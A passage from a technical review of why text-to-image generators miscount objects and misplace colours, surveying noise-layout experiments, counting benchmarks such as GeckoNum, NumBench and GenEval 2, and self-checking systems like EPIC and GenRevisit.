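- They took the difference in output between "four" and "two" and added it to a request for twelve, in case it pointed towards "more". The typical crowd shrank from eight objects to four.
- Two versions that other researchers had trained with rewards followed small numbers better than the original (0.95 and 0.92), but scored 0.38 and 0.32 on large ones.
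- They trained a small add-on to the network on 1,653 of its own pictures, labelled with the number of objects. It learned numbers up to about twelve. Beyond that, people's counts showed no clear advantage over an add-on trained on shuffled labels.

The add-on with shuffled labels drew 33 to 36 objects for every requested count from 12 to 25. The network can therefore draw many objects, but it hasn't learned which number words should produce them.

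### Placing the count in the noise

Yue and Vance got much better results by supplying the number as a layout. They cut out an object from one of the generator's own pictures, arranged the requested number of copies in a grid and mixed the grid with noise:

$$z_\sigma=(1-\sigma)\,E(\text{grid})+\sigma\,\epsilon$$

$E$ converts the grid into the generator's internal format and $\epsilon$ is random noise. With $\sigma$ set to 0.909, the grid had a weight of only 9%. The generator then completed the remaining 31 of its 40 steps with the ordinary prompt. People found the exact number in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when the generator had only the prompt.

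Describing the same grid in words hardly helped. Prompts such as "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four" gave the exact number in at most 6.9% of pictures, according to an automatic counter. A grid of plain ellipses in the object's average colour gave the exact number in 24%, and a grid of the object itself in 52%. Yue and Vance also gave three of the generators a grid and a prompt with different numbers. The generators drew the prompt's number in at most 3.5% of pictures and kept the grid's number in 50% to 64%, after a correction for chance. But when the prompt named a different object of a similar shape, Stable Diffusion repainted most of the grid as that object in 75% of pictures. Yue and Vance present the method as a test, not a remedy, because it lowers image quality and needs another program to do the counting.

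Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a stronger conclusion about noise in an earlier study, *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on artificial pictures of 1 to 50 line-drawn objects on a grey background, then combined each of 100 starting noises with 3,000 prompts. When the prompts requested between 30 and 50 objects, half of the pictures made from each noise clustered around counts specific to that noise, whatever number the prompt requested. Pictures made from the same noise also had objects in nearly the same places.

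Yue and Vance found the same fixed layouts in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but not the fixed counts. The difference may come from Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning, which used simple pictures with clearly separated objects. In such pictures, the objects' positions largely determine the count, while in an ordinary photograph of a crowd, small objects can more easily appear or merge.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the noise to match the requested number of objects. They drew one box for each object and reduced the noise inside the boxes to a tenth of its strength, in both training and testing. This raised exact-count accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3% overall, and from 3.8% to 75.0% for more than 30 objects. Listing every object separately in the prompt raised it only to 25.8%. On more natural pictures of two to six objects, a similar change to the noise raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%.

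To test whether more data or larger models would solve the problem, they also fine-tuned three generators, with 2.5 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 500,000 of the artificial pictures. Training on 1,000 pictures reduced FLUX.1-dev's average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, but after training on 500,000 it was still 4.5. Exact-count accuracy stayed below 23% at every dataset size.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that more pictures don't help when the amount of training stays the same. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the limit is inherent to the architecture of diffusion models, because they didn't test longer training of the whole network. Every run had 10,000 steps with 64 pictures each, or 640,000 pictures in total. Training used each picture in the smallest dataset about 640 times, but each picture in the largest only 1.3 times. It also updated only small add-on matrices,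 not the full networks.

Another test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that noise is not the only obstacle. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) had used generators to classify finished pictures, including pictures that test attribute binding, by adding noise to a picture and checking which caption best helps the generator predict that noise. Zhao and colleagues applied this method to pictures of 1 to 50 rabbits, with captions that differed only in the number. Before fine-tuning, FLUX.1-dev's answers clustered around 14 for smaller groups and 30 for larger ones. The layout was already correct in these pictures, so a bad starting layout can't explain the errors, and the generator's link between number words and visible quantities must itself be coarse.

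### Colours and counts without CLIP

Colours also leak to the wrong place in generators that don't use CLIP, so CLIP isn't a necessary cause of the problem. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) had people check whether generators gave two objects their correct colours. DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5, got both objects right in 35.6% of cases, compared with 20.7% for Stable Diffusion. But colours leaked more often in DeepFloyd IF (73.0% compared with 64.9%). The two generators differ in more than their text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of T5.

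The same paper reduced leakage in DeepFloyd IF from 73.0% to 60.6% by using the prompt's grammar to control where each attribute applies in the cross-attention. The share of pictures with both objects right rose from 35.6% to 43.1%. T5 stayed the same, so part of the fault must come from how the drawing network distributes the information it receives.

To test numbers, Yue and Vance could remove CLIP from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its developers had randomly left out each text encoder during training, so it still works when one encoder's output is replaced with zeros. The order scores below are based on an automatic counter's results for 64 kinds of object.

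| Encoders in use | Order, 2 to 8 | Order, 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and T5 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| CLIP only | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| T5 only | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Removing CLIP made the generator worse at following small numbers and didn't help with large ones. With T5 alone, it typically drew two objects for "twelve" and one for "twenty" or "thirty". In another test, Yue and Vance kept both encoders but gave them different numbers. Changing the number given to either encoder could move the count in the right direction between two and four, but not between twelve and twenty-five.

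This is the most direct test of CLIP's part in counting errors, but the network learned to draw with both encoders usually present. A network trained from the start with T5 alone might use T5 better, as the results of Wang and colleagues suggest. Generators that never had CLIP also often draw the wrong number. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, Qwen-Image drew the exact number in 21% of its pictures and FLUX.2 [klein] in 13%. For smaller numbers, an automatic counter that tends to miss objects found the exact number in 66% of FLUX.2 [klein]'s pictures for "two", 52% for "four" and 20% for "six".

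## How released image generators handle counts and colours

Researchers can swap encoders or reuse noise only in generators whose parts they can access. They can test commercial systems such as ChatGPT's image generator and Google's Nano Banana only by sending prompts and checking the pictures that come back.

The first tests were informal. After OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022, people asked it for a few objects at a time and counted the objects in the images. Early formal tests were also small. Only 19 of DrawBench's 200 prompts dealt with counting, which is enough to show that a generator miscounts but too few to give much idea of how often, or at what number the errors start.

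### Counting to ten

*Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 generators with GeckoNum, a set of 1,386 prompts. The simplest prompts specify one to ten objects of one kind, such as "7 kangaroos". Others combine several kinds or add colours, such as "Four red cats and four red mushrooms".

Five people counted the objects in each picture without seeing the prompt, and their most common answer was used as the count. At least three of the five agreed in more than 96% of cases. Each kind of object had its own question, so a picture could have the right number of cats but the wrong number of mushrooms.

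| Generator | Exact number |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 45.2% |
| Midjourney v6 | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 40.0% |
| Imagen-C | 34.9% |
| Imagen-D | 28.5% |
| SD-XL | 22.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.3% |
| Guessing | 10.0% |

These averages cover all the exact-number prompts. Accuracy was highest for the smallest numbers and fell quickly with each increase. It also depended heavily on the rest of the prompt.

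The ranking is only weak evidence that CLIP is to blame. The original Imagen used T5, and both Imagen models in the table beat SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which use CLIP. But Imagen-D did worse than Imagen-C despite having about four times as many parameters in its core components. The two models had different training data, which may have mattered more than size.

### Counting to one hundred

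*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 100. Its 640,000 prompts cover 1,600 kinds of object and use every number from 1 to 100 equally often. Half of the prompts ask for one kind of object and half for two, such as "11 cats and 9 dogs".

The researchers ran all the prompts through two open generators, SD-XL and FLUX.2 [dev], and two methods designed to control objects more precisely, CountGen and Bounded Attention. They also ran 3,200 of the prompts through five commercial systems: OpenAI's image generator, Gemini, Sora, Midjourney and Grok.

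NumBench gives partial credit for a near miss. If a prompt asks for $n$ objects and the detectors find $\hat n$, the score is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|\hat n-n|}{n}\right)$$

If a prompt asks for 20 objects and the model draws 15, the picture therefore scores 0.75, although its exact-count accuracy is zero. When a prompt names two kinds of object, the benchmark averages the errors for each kind. If a prompt asks for three cats and two dogs and the picture has five cats and no dogs, the total is right but the score is only 0.17.

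The next table gives scores for prompts with one kind of object.

| Generator or method | 1 to 25 | 26 to 50 | 51 to 75 | 76 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| CountGen | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Wadhwa and colleagues graded the commercial systems with a stricter version of the score, which weights each detected object by the detector's confidence. The best commercial system scored below 0.75 on requests for up to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100.

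The OpenAI results don't cover the company's current generators. Wadhwa and colleagues collected the OpenAI pictures through ChatGPT in January and February 2025, when it still used DALL-E 3. Their collection from all the commercial systems ran from January 2025 to July 2026.

The scores probably also understate how well generators handle ordinary requests. Half of the prompts include terms such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped", which make objects hard to count. The confidence weighting lowers scores further. If the prompt is for three dogs and the detector finds three with a confidence of 0.8 each, they count as 2.4 dogs, and a perfect picture scores 0.8.

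Results for requests above 50 are less reliable because people also struggle to count crowded pictures. Agreement between three human counters fell from 0.82 for requests up to 25 to 0.33 for requests above 75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The correlation between the detectors' results and people's counts fell from above 0.80 to about 0.40.

The near tie between SD-XL and FLUX.2 [dev] is surprising because, in Yue and Vance's study, even the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] was more likely than SD-XL to draw the exact number of objects when that number was large. NumBench's scores may therefore be more useful for measuring how accuracy falls as numbers grow than for comparing generators.

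### Running out of room

A generator can also lose objects for a reason unrelated to embeddings. In a simple model by Wadhwa and colleagues, a picture has $M$ regions, each large enough for one visible object. If the generator places $n$ objects in random regions, some may land in the same region and merge.

A given region stays empty if all $n$ objects miss it, which happens with probability $(1-1/M)^n$. The expected number of visible objects is therefore

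$$M\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n\right]$$

When the picture is mostly empty, about $n(n-1)/(2M)$ objects are lost, because there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of objects and each pair has a $1/M$ chance of sharing a region. Doubling a large requested count therefore roughly quadruples the number lost.

With 200 regions, the model gives these results:

| Objects requested | Average number visible | Chance that none merge |
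|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 80% |
| 20 | 19.1 | 37% |
| 50 | 44.3 | 0.1% |

Even a generator with the exact count would almost never draw exactly fifty objects this way. Better placement prevents most of the loss. If the generator places each object in an empty region 90% of the time and in a random one otherwise, a request for fifty gives 49.4 visible objects on average.

This fits NumBench's finding that prompts asking for a grid averaged 0.45, while those asking for a scene or a random arrangement averaged 0.31 and 0.32. But a grid may also make objects larger, separate them from the background or make them easier for the detectors to find. Wadhwa and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that merging causes the errors, and they don't give a matching average for prompts without layout instructions.

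Merging can't explain the whole decline. If every error were a missing object, FLUX.2 [dev]'s scores would correspond to about 16 visible objects for a typical request between 51 and 75, but only about 9 for one between 76 and 100. If objects merged into a fixed number of regions, requesting more of them would never reduce the expected number visible. The detectors may have missed more objects in the most crowded pictures, or the generator may have produced a different kind of scene for the largest requests.

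Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew more than thirty objects with one of Yue and Vance's add-ons, so lack of room also doesn't explain why it drew so few without one.

### GenEval and its ageing detector

Many papers measure colours and small counts with *GenEval* (2023), a set of 553 short prompts with at most four objects of a kind. The object detector Mask2Former finds the objects in each picture, and CLIP scores help to check their colours. Judging the colour of one detected object at a time avoids most of CLIP's difficulty matching colours to objects.

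GenEval scores single colours separately from bound ones. The prompt "a photo of a blue carrot" tests a single colour, while "a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog" tests whether each object gets its own colour. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) tested the 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein], which scored 91% on single colours, 71% on bound colours and 80% on counting.

Some of those failures may be errors by the detector. Mun and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected. The pictures came from their own system, EPIC, which checks and corrects images that FLUX.2 [klein] generates.

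| Task | Pictures GenEval rejected | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Single colours | 41 | 29 |
| Bound colours | 90 | 75 |

In one case the prompt specified three apples and the detector counted only two. In another the detector failed to find a black teddy bear. Mun and colleagues attribute such errors to a fixed detector that can fail to recognise objects in images from newer generators.

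If GPT-5.5 judged every picture correctly, EPIC's true accuracy would be about 98% for counting instead of 87%, and about 96% for bound colours instead of 78%. Single colours would rise from 89% to 97%, leaving almost no gap between single and bound colours. But GPT-5.5 didn't recheck the pictures that GenEval had accepted, some of which may be wrong. EPIC had also checked its own pictures beforehand, so the ones GenEval rejected were probably correct more often than an ordinary generator's rejected pictures.

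The detector rejects correct pictures more often for some methods than for others. Mun and colleagues also had FLUX.2 [klein] generate 32 pictures for each prompt and used NVILA, a vision-language model, to choose one. GenEval accepted 98% of the chosen counting pictures, perhaps because NVILA tended to choose pictures with clearly separated objects.

### GenEval 2

GenEval 2, a 2025 replacement for GenEval, has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each. One prompt is "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin". A vision-language model, rather than a detector, checks each image by answering a question about each requirement, such as "How many flamingos are in the image?" or "Are the flamingos green?" The score for a requirement is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

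The benchmark uses the arithmetic mean of these probabilities to estimate what share of the requirements a picture meets. It uses the geometric mean to estimate whether the picture meets all of them, because one low probability lowers that mean sharply. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.63 and a geometric mean of 0.43.

The scores below come from Mun and colleagues and from *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026). *Look Back to Move Forward* presents GenRevisit, another system that checks and edits its own pictures, and takes the scores of competing systems from earlier papers.

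| System | Counts | Attributes | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein], 4 billion parameters | 51.9 | 81.7 | 25.1 |
| FLUX.2 [klein], 9 billion parameters | 57.6 | 88.9 | 34.2 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 65.5 | 95.1 | 42.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 62.8 | 75.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 66.9 | 65.2 | 29.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 76.4 | 95.1 | 63.4 |
| EPIC, using FLUX.2 [klein] | 85.0 | 92.2 | 71.5 |
| GenRevisit, using Qwen-Image-2512 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 84.3 |

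All the generators that draw each picture in one attempt, except Qwen-Image-2512, do better on attributes than on counts. Part of this gap may come from the questions. The correct answer to "Are the flamingos green?" is "yes", which vision-language models tend to give too readily, while the question about how many flamingos there are requires an exact answer.

The attribute score doesn't isolate binding, because it combines colours with materials and patterns, and prompts that describe one kind of object, such as "five blue pigs", with prompts that give several objects different attributes. The original GenEval scores single colours and bound colours separately, but its detector makes both scores less reliable.

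Scores from different papers may not be fully comparable. Wang and colleagues list the first Nano Banana at 87 for actions, such as one animal chasing another, and its successor at 56. A change in grading seems a more likely explanation than a real decline of that size, so small differences between systems in the table mean little.

### Generators that check their own pictures

EPIC raises FLUX.2 [klein]'s counting score from 57.6 to 85.0 without changing the generator. A language model first turns the prompt into a fixed list of conditions. For "three red cups to the left of four blue bowls", the list would include the two numbers, the two colours and the position of the cups.

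An object detector then counts the cups at two levels of confidence. EPIC accepts the number if both counts are three, and treats the result as uncertain if three lies between them. For colours, EPIC crops the picture around each cup and uses SigLIP 2 to compare the crop with text such as "a photo of a red cup". SigLIP 2 is a dual encoder, but each crop contains little besides the cup, so the model has less need to work out which colour belongs to which object.

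When a condition fails, EPIC either edits the picture or starts again with a reworded prompt. If the detector has found some cups and bowls but too few cups, EPIC edits the picture to add the missing ones. It can also remove one extra cup, but it draws a new picture if there are several extras. A wrong position usually leads to a new picture, because an edit would have to rearrange the scene.

Targeted corrections improved counts much more than choosing from many pictures did. Using NVILA to pick the best of 32 pictures raised the counting score only from 57.6 to 61.6. EPIC, which makes targeted corrections, reached 85.0 with an average of 13.6 generations or edits per prompt.

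Mun and colleagues audited a sample of EPIC's checks with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and estimated that EPIC was right 87.5% of the time when it accepted a count. But it failed to accept about a quarter of correct counts, which causes unnecessary edits.

Checking also takes time. EPIC needed 176 seconds per prompt, compared with 4 seconds for a single picture. Prompts with many requirements remained difficult. The whole-prompt score fell from 89 for prompts with three requirements to 48 for those with ten.

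The improvement was much less visible on DrawBench's more varied prompts. People judged EPIC's pictures a better match to the prompt than single-attempt pictures 54% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

GenRevisit can also return to an earlier picture, which is useful because fixing one detail may spoil another. For a prompt about three cats chasing five sheep, one picture had the right number of sheep but no chase, and another showed the chase but had too few sheep. The system that produced GenRevisit's training examples added a sheep to the second picture, although the first had a higher score.

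GenRevisit averaged 2.62 generations or edits per prompt, with a limit of five. Its planning model learned first from GPT-5.5's attempts at similar training prompts, then from its own. Without this training, the planning model raised Qwen-Image-2512's counting score only from 66.9 to 72.4.

GenRevisit's counting score of 90.3 is a generous estimate. While working on a picture, the system receives answers from the same kind of grader to the same questions that determine its final score. It then submits the picture with the highest score. If the grader mistakes six flowers for seven in one picture, the system may choose that picture because of the mistake. EPIC's counting result is more independent because EPIC counts with an object detector, while GenEval 2 grades with questions.

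GenRevisit also scored 98.8% on counting in the original GenEval. But those prompts ask for at most four objects, and neither GenEval nor GenEval 2 tests numbers as high as those in NumBench, so GenRevisit may still fail at larger counts, such as sixty rabbits.

### The newest commercial systems

On GenEval 2, Nano Banana 2 scores higher on counts than the listed open generators when each draws one picture, and it ties with FLUX.2 [dev] on attributes. Its counting score of 76.4 suggests that it still miscounts fairly often, even with small groups, and its whole-prompt score of 63.4 suggests that it often misses at least one requirement.

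The same paper reports a score for only one OpenAI model, the older GPT-Image-1.5. It scored 75.0 on GenEval++, another benchmark that combines requirements in prompts such as "three benches, two tennis rackets, and two giraffes". Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 77.5. These are overall scores, so they don't separate counts from colours.

None of these benchmark results comes from GPT-Image-2.5 or 2.6. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promises sharper details, more natural lighting and more precise editing. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 50% faster generation and says that characters and products stay consistent during edits. These improvements could help a user correct a picture with the wrong number of dogs, but they don't show how often the first attempt has the right number.

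ChatGPT Images 2.0 can also search the web and verify its outputs, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. OpenAI says this makes it more reliable, but the claim doesn't separate the effect of checking from improvements to the generator itself.

### Better pictures and unknown causes

Most companies behind closed image generators have not published which text encoders they use. A new version may also have different training data, a larger drawing network or extra steps before and after drawing. A better score on prompts such as "three dogs" could come from any of these changes.

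EPIC raises FLUX.2 [klein]'s counting score by 27 points through a combination of reworded prompts, checks and edits, without changing the text encoder or drawing network. Someone who saw only the finished pictures might wrongly conclude that the generator had learned to understand numbers better.

Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect on attributes. In the scores collected by Wang and colleagues, Qwen-Image-2512's attribute score rose from 65.2 to 81.1 when a language model rewrote the prompts, while its counting score fell from 66.9 to 64.0. If a commercial system rewrites prompts without showing users, its colours could improve without any change to its encoder or drawing network.
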